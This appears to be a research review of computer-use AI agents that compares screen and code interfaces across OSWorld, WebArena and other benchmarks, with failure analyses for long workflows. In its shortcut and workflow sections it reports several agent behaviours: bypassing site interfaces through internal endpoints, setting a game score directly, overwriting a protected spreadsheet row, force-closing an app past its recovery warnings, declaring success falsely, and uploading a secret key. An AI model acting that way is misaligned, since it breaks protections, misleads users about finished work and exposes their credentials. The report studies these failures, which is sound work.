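Even an agent that never missed a click would have to use controls made for people. A window shows a small part of a file at a time, and most clicks change one thing. A text agent can read the whole file, change every line with one command, and get an error message if the command fails. The action interface itself may therefore have limited computer-use agents in 2025. If so, the same model should do much better on the same task when it can write code instead of clicking.

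### Filling in blank cells

In one OSWorld task, the agent has to fill blank spreadsheet cells with the value above. Suppose the column has 60 separate gaps spread over 400 rows. The obvious manual method is to click the filled cell above a gap, Shift-click the last blank cell, and press Ctrl+D to copy the value down. That takes three actions per gap, or 180 in all, plus scrolling. An agent that makes an unnoticed mistake in one action in 200 has a 41% chance of filling the column without an error.

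A better spreadsheet user would write a formula in an empty column that takes the original cell's value if it has one and otherwise the value from the row above. They would then copy the formula down and paste the results over the original column. This takes about a dozen actions, however long the column is, so some of the extra actions that seem to come from clicking are due to not knowing the program.

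A script needs a few lines to open the file, go down the column, write the last value it found into each empty cell, and save. One more line counts the blanks that remain, while an agent at the screen would have to scroll through all 400 rows to check for them. A script can also go wrong if somebody once typed a space into a cell. The cell looks blank on the screen but isn't empty in the file, so the script leaves it alone and copies the space into the empty cells below.

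### Adding code to web and desktop agents

Many websites have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets other programs read or change the site's data without opening a page. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested three GPT-4o agents on WebArena. The browsing agent read each page as an accessibility tree. The API agent used only the sites' APIs, which it called from Python. The hybrid agent could switch between the two methods at any step. The browsing agent completed 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%.

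One task was to count the commits, or saved changes, that a certain user had made to a GitLab project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of commits and scrolled. Other people's commits filled the top of the page, and the agent ran out of time after 15 steps and answered zero. The API agent fetched the list and counted the right entries in three lines of code.

The benefit of using APIs depended on their quality. GitLab has 988 API commands, and the success rate there rose from 12.8% to 43.9%. In the online store's back office, it fell from 22.0% to 20.3%. The forum's API was so limited that the researchers added 13 commands, which raised the API agent's score there from 9.4% to 18.9%. In a sample of 100 tasks from all the sites, half were impossible through APIs alone. For example, the API agent found no command for deleting a product's negative reviews. The hybrid agent got the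 product's address from the API and deleted the reviews in the browser.

With METR's formula and usual slope, going from 14.8% to 38.9% makes the horizon 4.5 times as long, a little over two doublings. None of these agents depended on aiming a mouse at a picture, so this gain is separate from the one GPT-4o got on OSWorld when a specialised model did its clicking. Some of the gain came from preparation. The researchers had looked up the API documentation for each site, or had GPT-4o write it where none existed, and a browsing agent doesn't need this documentation. It also made the prompts long, and the API agent cost about $1.20 per task, compared with $0.10 for the browsing agent.

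On desktop tasks, code alone did worse than clicking. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which OpenAI's o3 made the plan and handed each piece of work either to a model that wrote scripts or to one that clicked. On OSWorld, the agent completed 35.73% of the tasks with scripts only, 50.68% with clicks only, and 60.76% with both. Scripts did worst in everyday programs such as the browser and the mail client, where they completed 16.17% of the tasks, against 58.80% for clicking. In the office programs, scripts completed 40.88% and clicking 43.50%, but the two together completed 64.80%, so they must have been good at different tasks or at different parts of the same ones.

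o4-mini wrote the scripts. It is weaker than o3, but that doesn't seem to have mattered. When o3 took over the scripting as well, the combined score was slightly lower, at 58.72%.

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao et al., 2025) gave agents 158 ready-made commands to use alongside the mouse and keyboard. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Installing an extension in VS Code, for example, takes at least four steps with the mouse but only one command. With the commands available, o3's score rose from 8.3% to 20.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 40.1% to 43.3%. In METR's terms, o3's horizon more than tripled and Sonnet's grew by about 16%.

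The weaker screen agent had much more room to improve with shortcuts. Jia and colleagues also allowed o3 only 15 steps, compared with 50 for Sonnet, and each saved step matters more under a tight limit. Both gains may be slightly overstated because some of the commands came from solutions o3 had written for OSWorld's own tasks, although reviewers removed those that fitted only one task.

### The same models without a screen

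By 2026, models were good enough at clicking that researchers could test how much worse they did without the screen. For *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), Bowen Wang installed two coding agents inside OSWorld-Verified's virtual machines and gave them the tasks as written. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 54.0%, compared with 78.7% for the same model working from the screen. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, scored 49.9%, compared with 78.0% for that model working from the screen.

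Much of that difference seems to come from the grading. An audit of the results raised Codex's success rate to 71.8% and Claude Code's to 68.5%. Wang published 355 recorded runs for each agent, so the audit added about 63 successes for Codex, equal to nearly two in five of its original failures. In Qian's audit, the share was only about one in ten.

Code probably produces more of these disputes because OSWorld's graders check for the state that a person using the program would leave behind. A script can make the requested change but leave something else in a different state. For example, it can update a file on disk while the open window still shows the old version. Whether that counts as success is partly a matter of opinion.

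*Towards Universal Digital Agents* gives audited scores only for the coding agents, which favours them in the comparison. If graders wrongly failed the screen agents at the rate Qian found, the screen agents' scores would rise to about 81% and 80%, and the coding agents would trail by 9 to 12 points.

An appendix to *WeaveBench* (2026) reports a more even test with GPT-5.5. A single AI judge graded the command-line agent and the screen agent on whether they had done what the user intended in the same OSWorld tasks, and people audited the judging. The command-line agent scored 79.1% and the screen agent 77.3%, a difference of six or seven tasks. Epoch AI had estimated that about 45% of OSWorld tasks could be done largely in a terminal or by script, so the command-line agent, which can't see the screen, did much better than that estimate suggested.

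Free-form code is close to the best case for a text agent. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of access on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Their command-line agents could change things only through ready-made commands for each program, and could not edit the files directly. The screen agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% of the tasks from the screen and 24.3% with commands. GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% from the screen and 24.3% with commands. GPT-5.5, which was tested only with commands, passed 48.2%.

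The main problem was the commands, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the graders checked. Missing or faulty commands accounted for 94% of 80 sampled failures by GPT-5.5. After the researchers repaired the commands, GPT-5.5 scored 69.3%. They used the graders to identify what to repair, so that score is an upper limit rather than what a user could expect.

Windows and menus also give an agent information that a command line may not. A menu lists what the program can do. When an agent adds an object with the mouse, the program gives it a default name, but an agent using commands may have to guess that name and sometimes gets it wrong. Similarly, *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) points out that web APIs offer a far narrower range of actions than web pages do.

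The difference nearly disappears when both interfaces offer the same operations. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared such interfaces on four sets of tasks. Their scores were always within four points of each other, and the screen interface scored higher on two of the sets.

Code still has a large lead on tasks that combine many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) used 45 phone tasks picked to suit the command line, and unsurprisingly all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents. The differences between kinds of task are more informative. Command-line agents led by about 52 points on tasks such as finding the top few items in a long list, and by less on tasks that repeat one simple operation.

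| Test | Model | Screen | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 2024 | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| OSWorld, 2025 | Three OpenAI models | 50.7% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| OSWorld-Verified, 2026, code score audited | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 71.8% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified, 2026, code score audited | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 68.5% | – |
| OSWorld, 2026, one judge for both | GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 79.1% | – |
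| 440 desktop tasks, 2026, ready-made commands only | Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | – |

### Office work from screenshots alone

Some of the "screen" scores above may come partly from scripts that the agent typed into OSWorld's terminal. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a December study by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, prevented this. It has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files, makes its edits in the browser and saves. A script then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

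The agent could click, type, scroll, switch tabs and batch several actions together. It had no accessibility tree and no direct access to the files. The page's code didn't help either, because Office for the web draws much of its interface on a canvas. Most tasks allowed 120 turns, and all had a two-hour limit.

On Artificial Analysis's 52 browser tasks, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Two tasks that require following a drawn line accounted for most of the points they lost. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three scored at least 99.5%. Artificial Analysis had meant to publish a benchmark, but found no fair way to make the tasks hard enough to separate the top models by browser skill.

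Terra, Opus, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. METR had attributed the gap in 2025 to misplaced clicks.

The remaining problem was misread values, which caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. The agents seldom detected their mistakes. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with a report that the work was done and no mention of any limitation. Rerunning the task only partly helps, because models often get the same items wrong each time. For four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model had failed in every attempt.

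Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same briefs and files but replaced the browser with tools for running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, which was about the most they could have gained. The difference in cost was larger. An attempt by Opus cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code, while one by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code.

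This reverses the cost difference in *Beyond Browsing*, where the API agent cost more than the browsing agent. There, the browsing agent read short text descriptions of pages, while the API agent had to read long lists of commands. In the office tasks, the browser agent needs a stream of screenshots, while the code agent can rely on file formats and programming tools that the model can already use.

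The study also included 25 longer banking tasks, each with a median of ten source files and a limit of 350 to 900 turns. Using code instead of the browser cut the cost of these tasks by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. For Terra, the browser cost about five times as much as code on the banking tasks, compared with twice as much on the office tasks. The gap is probably wider on the banking tasks because an agent using the browser has to page through each source file on the screen, perhaps more than once, while a script can load and search them all.

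The 98% is the share of credit earned rather than the share of tasks fully completed, so it can't be used in METR's formula. The setting also favored the agents, because Excel, Word and PowerPoint must be among the most familiar programs and their windows mostly stay still while the agent computes its next action.

### Batches and scripts in long workflows

In the hour-long workflows of *OSWorld 2.0*, agents completed more tasks when they could batch their actions. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 13.9% to 18.2% and Opus 4.8 from 18.5% to 20.6%. These gains are only about five and two tasks out of 108, so they may be partly due to luck. Batching had a much clearer effect on the number of steps, which fell from 318 to 161 for Opus 4.7 and from 191 to 103 for Opus 4.8.

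Batching reduced the number of steps Opus 4.8 took, but it raised the average number of separate tool calls per task from 191 to 482 and cut the cost by only 5%. The model looked at the screen less often, which suits a form whose 20 fields stay in place but is riskier on a page that changes after each entry.

Agents also mixed clicking and scripting in different proportions. Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly, with 37% on scripted work and 37% on the graphical interface, whereas GPT-5.5 spent 78% on scripted work. Both approaches seem to work better than changing course often. MiniMax M3, which changed course most often, scored zero on 45% of the tasks, compared with 31% for Opus 4.7 and 19% for GPT-5.5. However, MiniMax M3 is a weaker model in any case, so its frequent changes may be a result of that weakness rather than the cause of its low scores.

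Some developers now train models to mix clicking with writing code. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that used the command line for 40.7% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer workflows. The Qwen model trained for *CUA-Universe* (2026) completed 41 more of 244 OSWorld tasks when it had a command line as well as the screen, a gain of 17 percentage points. The gain was much larger than Claude Sonnet 4's from ready-made commands in 2025, perhaps because the Qwen model had been trained to switch between the screen and the command line.

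A script can also do damage that the program would have prevented. In a purchasing workflow in OSWorld 2.0, the agent has to add approved orders to a workbook that contains a protected row. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's XML directly, where the protection had no effect, and overwrote the row. In another task, it had to create an animated transition in a presentation program but produced a series of rendered pictures instead. The pictures may look similar when played, but the user can't edit them as a transition.

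### The objection that agents avoid the interface

Steelman Labs, which is developing its own screen agent, considers such shortcuts a sign of failure. Its *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) gives several examples from OSWorld 2.0. Asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address that receives bookings and sent the reservation there. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in much the same way. In a game task, Opus 4.7 tried to set the score to 150 with a direct call to the site instead of playing.

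According to Steelman Labs, agents reverse-engineer websites because they can't use an interface as well as a person can. Clicking a button is much easier than reverse-engineering a website, but the agent uses an expensive model's reasoning to avoid the click. High scores are therefore weak evidence of how well agents do work that can be done only through the screen. As further evidence, the company cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reaction times and hand control. People complete more than 95% of them, and models complete far fewer.

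One argument for allowing scripts is that users want the result. Someone who needs a train ticket doesn't care which buttons the agent pressed, and might well skip the website's six pages themselves if they knew how. METR's software tasks don't dictate a method either. If scripts are part of the product, a test that forbids them will underestimate what the product can do.

This reply works for the train ticket but not for the game, where the score means nothing if nobody played. It also assumes that the shortcut leaves everything else as it should be. A website may show the cancellation terms or check for a double booking before it sends a reservation, and an agent that goes straight to the internal address can miss both. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent kept force-closing LibreOffice and ignoring its document recovery warnings to get on with the task, which the user would have found out later.

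Steelman Labs overstates how common the shortcuts are. It says agents took them in most of the tasks, but XLANG Lab's review of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 found that they bypassed the visible interface in about a third. The idea that agents take shortcuts because they can't click also looks weaker than it did in July. In Artificial Analysis' tests, the leading models had to work through the screen, and they made almost no mistakes with the mouse and keyboard. At least in office programs, the best agents of December 2026 script because it is cheaper.

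The objection is stronger for interfaces that move, such as games and drifting pop-ups, because the agent has to time its actions, unlike in a static spreadsheet.

### What the interface costs

Working through a screen used to lower the success rate of weak screen agents considerably. In 2024, access to APIs lengthened GPT-4o's web horizon by two doublings. If its software horizon was five minutes, its web horizon without APIs was four to six doublings shorter, depending on which human timings are used for WebArena, so APIs closed two of those doublings. For the best models of 2026, using the screen lowers success on short tasks by zero to a few percentage points, provided that agents that click and agents that write code are judged by the same standard. A poor set of commands can lower success far more than the screen does.

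The larger drawback of working through the browser is now the expense, which was two to three times as high for office tasks and roughly five to ten times as high for the longer banking tasks. This doesn't directly shorten a time horizon, which is based on successes regardless of their cost, but it can do so indirectly if a limit on steps or spending stops the agent before it finishes.

Estimates of how much longer clicking takes vary more. On 343 tasks in *OpenComputer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 141 seconds with code and 622 seconds working from the screen, though it passed fewer tasks with code. In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' test, Opus 4.7 took 249 seconds with ready-made commands and 346 seconds from the screen. Most of the extra time comes from looking at the screen again after each action, which adds up over a long task.

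On the desktop, part of the disadvantage of clicking comes from poor vision, since a script removes the need to aim. So if better clicking and access to code each double an agent's horizon, the two together may not quadruple it. That makes it hard to say how much of METR's gap of 40 to 100 times came from the interface alone. On OSWorld in 2025, adding scripts to an agent that could already click fairly well made its horizon only about 1.6 times as long.

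The interface explains even less of the gap that remained in 2026. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 can write scripts at any point, but the best one at launch completed 20.6% of the workflows, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% in Anthropic's later tests. In the purchasing task where GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row, Opus 4.7 left the workbook's structure intact but failed because it missed one of the approvals.

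## Why success falls as tasks get longer

In a long workflow, an agent has many chances to miss a detail as small as one approval. Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, averaged 318 steps per workflow in OSWorld 2.0, while agents take about 30 steps per task in the original OSWorld.

### Small errors over many steps

If every step has the same chance of success, p, and one bad step ruins the task, the chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ. To finish half of its 30-step tasks, an agent must get 97.7% of its steps right. To finish half of its 318-step tasks, it needs 99.8%. At 97.7%, it would finish only about one in 1,500 of the 318-step tasks.

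This formula predicts Opus 4.7's score on long tasks surprisingly well. The model completed 78.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which over 30 steps implies a success rate of 99.2% per step. At that rate, it should complete 7% of the 318-step workflows. If a tenth of those short tasks were impossible to pass, its rate would be 99.5% per step and it should complete 22% of the workflows. Its actual score was 13.9%, between the two predictions. The match is partly luck, because the formula wrongly assumes that agents never recover from a mistake and that errors are independent.

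Recovery can matter as much as accuracy. An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong and never recovers will finish about one 318-step task in 600. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it will finish about half, although it's no better at any single step. (Repairs take extra steps, so the true figure is a little lower.)

Errors also come in clusters. In the OSWorld 2.0 task of rebuilding a support bracket from an engineering drawing, one agent worked for 202 steps, compared its part with a reference picture and rewrote its script twice. The holes were largely right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the run earned 35% of the credit. Careful work on the later steps couldn't correct the part unless the agent went back to the drawing.

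Failures also cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a reanalysis of METR's software data that looked at repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. All the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent working on METR's software tasks has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would take. Its 50% horizon would then work like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a 16-hour one, because it would have to get through two eight-hour stretches without failing.

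If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The constant-rate model fitted about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter. Its fit suggests that long tasks consist of many small ones, that failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

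People's success rate fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. About half of their attempts succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% still succeeded at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would leave 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. (The essay gives 6.25%, the figure for four.) People may have been better at correcting their own mistakes, or the average may have mixed strong and weak participants.

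In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the failure rate changes during a task. For an agent with a 50% horizon h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model in the data had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6. People had a k of about 0.37.

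| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 65% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 12% |

The curves differ most for very short and very long tasks, where METR has little data. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and the data don't show which curve is right.

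The two OSWorld suites allow a rough test on screen tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 78.0% on tasks of about 155 seconds. If its failure rate per minute of human time were constant, it would complete about one 96-minute workflow in 10,000. It completed about one in seven. A Weibull curve through both scores has a k of 0.57, or 0.73 if a tenth of the short tasks were impossible. This is close to the usual value for software. On this evidence, success falls with length at a similar pace on screens and in software, and screen horizons are shorter because the decline begins with much shorter tasks. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two scores, from suites that differ in grading and difficulty.

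The calculation based on steps came much closer than the one based on minutes because the number of steps grew more slowly than the time people need. The long workflows take people 37 times as long as the short tasks, but Opus 4.7 needed only about 11 times as many steps.

### Do agents get more reliable as they go?

A k below 1 suggests that an agent that gets through the first half hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next. But Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote that the same curve can appear even when no agent's reliability ever changes.

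Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers, with a half-life of ten minutes on one kind and three hours on the other. It completes 51% of the half-hour tasks, 40% of the one-hour tasks and 32% of the two-hour tasks. With a single constant failure rate, it would complete 51%, 26% and 7%. The decline slows because nearly all the long tasks it completes are the easier kind.

Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. At METR's usual slope, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so we can't tell from the curve whether an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

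Zhao found that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, did worse on the same steps when they were part of a longer task. The model was given a starting number and two lists. At each step, it had to multiply its current number by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. It tried each of 100 such chains eight times at a length of 24 steps and eight times at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

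In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, even when the model had to use only their first half. The lists added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). The second half of the 48-step runs also went much worse than the first. If both halves had been equally reliable, the success rate would have been about 50 percentage points higher.

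A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Neither model had tools, and chains of arithmetic are very different from office work. But the tests had no screen, so at least some of the decline in success on longer tasks must also occur in text agents.

### Too many steps, and slow ones

Screen agents make long tasks longer by taking unnecessary steps. In *OSWORLD-HUMAN*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) worked out by hand the fewest steps each OSWorld task requires and compared them with recorded runs by 16 agents. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. One of them had a success rate of 41.4%, but scored 15.6% when wasted steps were penalised.

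If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the task, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 43-step task about 65%. But some extra steps are checks and repairs that raise the chance of success, so an agent that skipped them might finish sooner and fail more often.

The extra steps are also slow. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two agents from 2025, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. To create a user account with access to a single folder, Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and GTA1 took 54 steps and nearly twice the time. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds.

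Most of this time goes to calling a large model to plan the next action or judge the last one: 76 to 96% for Agent S2, depending on the program, and 91 to 96% for GTA1. Screenshots and mouse or keyboard input took about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. GTA1 generates several possible actions at each step and uses a model to choose among them, which makes it slower but more accurate.

Late steps took up to three times as long as early ones because each call to the model includes the history of all the steps before it. Suppose the time per step rises steadily until it has tripled at step 50. An agent that needed only 25 steps would finish in 38% of the time a 50-step run takes, not 50%. Harnesses can shorten the history by dropping old screenshots, but the agent may lose information it still needs.

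*OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with experts on 113 tasks in programs such as GIMP, LibreOffice and Tableau. The experts had practised the tasks and took 11 to 48 seconds on average, depending on the program and type of task. Agent S3, running GPT-5, took 10 to 20 minutes. The paper reports that agents take 5 to 50 times as long as humans, although the averages in its results range from about 3 to 70 times as long.

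Most of those runs failed, so the ratio partly measures how long agents persist with tasks they can't do. No existing agent completed more than about 10% of the tasks in any group, and many kept trying until they reached the 30-step limit. An early mistake often led them to a screen they couldn't get back from, even after they had noticed the mistake.

Liu's team also built an agent that explores a program beforehand and records which functions it can and can't operate. The agent gives up early when a request needs a function it failed to learn. On long tasks in GIMP, this check cut its average time from 84 to 32 seconds, so without the check, it spent more than half its time on attempts that would probably have failed.

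Agents are no longer always slower than people. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, less than half the median human time. The comparison is rough, because Astra's time covers only a subset of the tasks and includes unfinished runs. The human timings also differ from those in OSExpert, where the experts had rehearsed. Long workflows probably suit agents better too, because they involve a lot of reading, which models do quickly.

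Newer models should be even faster if they write less before each action. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both of its November models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

### When the screen moves before the click

A slow success still counts toward a time horizon, but delay can make an agent fail when items on the screen are moving. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent must reserve a Paris hotel suite on a travel site where a discount pop-up drifts around the search results. By the time the agent clicks, the close button has moved, so the agent takes another screenshot and tries again.

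Even a slow-moving pop-up leaves an agent little time to close it. If the close button is 24 pixels wide and moves at 30 pixels per second, a click aimed at its center misses after 0.4 seconds. A model usually needs several seconds to choose an action. Thinking harder about where to click would help in most tasks, but here it makes the delay longer. In the September talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan compared today's agents to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them only to act.

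The *OSWorld 2.0* paper concludes that no amount of extra reasoning can solve this problem for an agent that works from separate screenshots, but in its own records Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. An agent can get lucky, and some agents avoid the problem by writing code. GPT-5.5 passed a task based on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over obstacles, by adding a script to the page. The script watched the pixels and pressed the keys without waiting for the model.

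Only six of the 108 workflows have elements that keep moving like this. GPT-5.5 completed three of them and Opus 4.7 completed two, well above their success rates on the whole suite, although some of those successes came from shortcuts. Screen agents do struggle with moving elements, but this can explain at most a few of the failures in OSWorld 2.0.

### Information lost along the way

Agents lose far more points by forgetting or overlooking things. One agent spent 493 steps on the expense claim. It read the rules on account codes at step 9, found the employee number in an old claim at step 139, and filled in the first page of the new form at step 290. It submitted the claim at step 492 and earned 76% of the credit. It had entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments.

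A person would probably keep the guidelines open beside the form or write down the important figures. Agents often keep this information only in a compressed record of their own reasoning, which can lose details. Yuan described agents that complete the hardest part of a workflow and then enter a simple number incorrectly because they read it hundreds of steps earlier.

XLANG Lab labelled the problems in 432 runs, 108 by each of four models. A run could have several labels.

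| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 20% | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| Lost track of the goal or a constraint | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Ran out of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

The most common problem in the table is stopping too early. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 runs and completed the task in only 14, so in nearly all of its failures the agent either wrongly treated the task as done or gave up. More steps would have helped Opus 4.7 in some cases but would almost never have helped GPT-5.5.

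These labels are only a rough guide. GPT-5.5 assigned them from summaries of the runs, including its own runs, and people then checked the results. It also judged that a mismatch with the environment or the grader might have been a factor in 31 to 43% of each model's runs. The figures also seem to conflict with the claim in *OSWorld 2.0* that agents don't struggle with basic control of the interface, since Opus 4.7 had trouble seeing or locating things in nearly half of its runs.

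The analysis also found that agents spent about 10% of their steps checking results and less than 7% recovering from mistakes and repairing them. Since most of the runs failed, the second figure more likely means that agents didn't notice their mistakes or didn't go back to fix them than that they rarely made any.

Agents also forgot details from the instructions, such as which file format the user wanted or how to name the result. When information was missing or contradictory, they often guessed instead of asking the simulated user. In the exchange student's visa application, for example, a bank certificate shows $12,000 but the program costs $18,000, and weaker agents submitted the application anyway.

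An agent can notice a problem and ask about it before going further. In one run, an agent completed all nine questionnaires, noticed the shortfall and stopped before signing to ask for a better certificate. The new file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, so the agent asked about that too. Only six tasks were designed to test whether agents ask, which is too few to show how often they do.

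### The purchase-order task

The purchasing workflow combines several of these problems. The user is an accountant filling in the month's purchase orders. The form already contains each team's requests, and a manager has posted the rules in a team chat, including budget limits, permitted suppliers and some exceptions. Further decisions are in direct messages.

The rules change while the agent works. One new message reverses an earlier decision about a camera for the marketing team. Later, the manager corrects two mistakes, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and naming a different approved supplier. If the agent has already rejected a $1,500 laptop from the newly approved supplier, it has to go back and approve it. An order from the old supplier may no longer be valid. The agent has to both notice the message and work out which finished entries it affects.

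GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row by editing the file directly. Opus 4.7 missed a late approval for a colleague called Emily to buy the sales program Salesforce. MiniMax M3 made both mistakes and also listed rejected requests.

A text agent could easily have made GPT-5.5's mistake, which had nothing to do with vision or clicking. Opus 4.7's mistake is harder to classify. New messages appear as brief notifications in a corner of the screen, so an agent that is reading something else may not capture them in any screenshot. A text agent's harness could put each new message straight into the model's input, but otherwise the agent would have to remember to check the chat again.

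Ten of the 108 workflows change during the run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of them, again a higher rate than on the whole suite. Their partial scores, however, were slightly lower than average. Late messages clearly cause mistakes, but these results don't show that workflows with late messages are harder.

### What text agents share

The best evidence on whether screens cause the loss of information comes from comparing GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 worked mostly through code and files, and it had less than half as many problems seeing the screen. Yet the two models completed almost the same share of tasks in the runs that XLANG Lab analysed. If screens caused most of the failures, GPT-5.5 should have done much better. The models may differ in other ways that affect the results, so this isn't a clean experiment, but working mostly in text evidently didn't prevent dropped constraints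 or false reports of success.

Information can also get lost in ordinary coding work. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab. At step 36 it saw a file of passwords and keys and decided they weren't relevant. At step 56 it read a program with a secret key written into the code. It later uploaded that program with the key still in it, and at step 391 it confirmed that the file was there. The run got full marks for the task, and only a separate safety check caught the leak. An agent working without a screen could have made the same mistake.

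Coding agents have an advantage because software often comes with ways to check it. A crash or a failed test shows that the work isn't finished, while an expense form with the wrong allowance looks complete. This difference comes more from the type of task than from working through a screen, since an agent that filled in the form through direct calls to the system would still have to compare every entry with the rules.

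Moving pop-ups and notifications that disappear between screenshots are mainly problems for agents that use screens. Screens also worsen problems that text agents share. Text agents carry a growing history too, but screenshots make it grow faster, and an agent that can see only part of a document at a time has to remember more of the rest.

Nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of long screen workflows for models released since August 2026. In Artificial Analysis's December tests of office work in a browser, the newest models still rarely detected their own errors, although the tasks were much shorter than most in OSWorld 2.0.

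Newer scores on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that the typical failure has changed. The completion rates and partial scores imply that Opus 4.8's incomplete runs earned 43% of the credit on average, and that Claude Fable 5.1's earned 62% in Anthropic's tests. Repairs to the tasks may account for some of that increase, but newer agents seem to get further into the workflows they fail and make fewer mistakes in them.

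## Training environments and data

More training on computer use might fix most of the weaknesses described so far, from missed clicks to unchecked forms. In 2025, however, models had been trained far less on computer use than on coding. If that is the main reason for the gap in task horizons between the two, the gap should shrink as developers produce more training material.

Programmers publish code with its tests and a record of every change. A developer can turn a fixed bug into a training exercise by removing the fix, asking a model to fix the bug and running the tests on the result. Mathematics exercises are even simpler, because a program only has to compare the model's answer with the right one. Office work provides much less training material. A finished spreadsheet doesn't record the clicks that produced it and rarely comes with a test of whether it is correct.

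Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *ScaleCUA* that captioned images are abundant online, while recordings of computer use are rare and expensive to collect. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) similarly contrasts the scarcity of computer-use data with the abundance of data for mathematics and code. *CUA-Gym* (2026) argues that the supply of automatically gradable tasks has repeatedly limited what agents can do, and that computer-use agents fell behind because they had so few. All three teams were presenting a remedy, so they had a reason to stress the shortage. The results of these and similar projects are better evidence than the arguments in their introductions.

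### From recordings to practice

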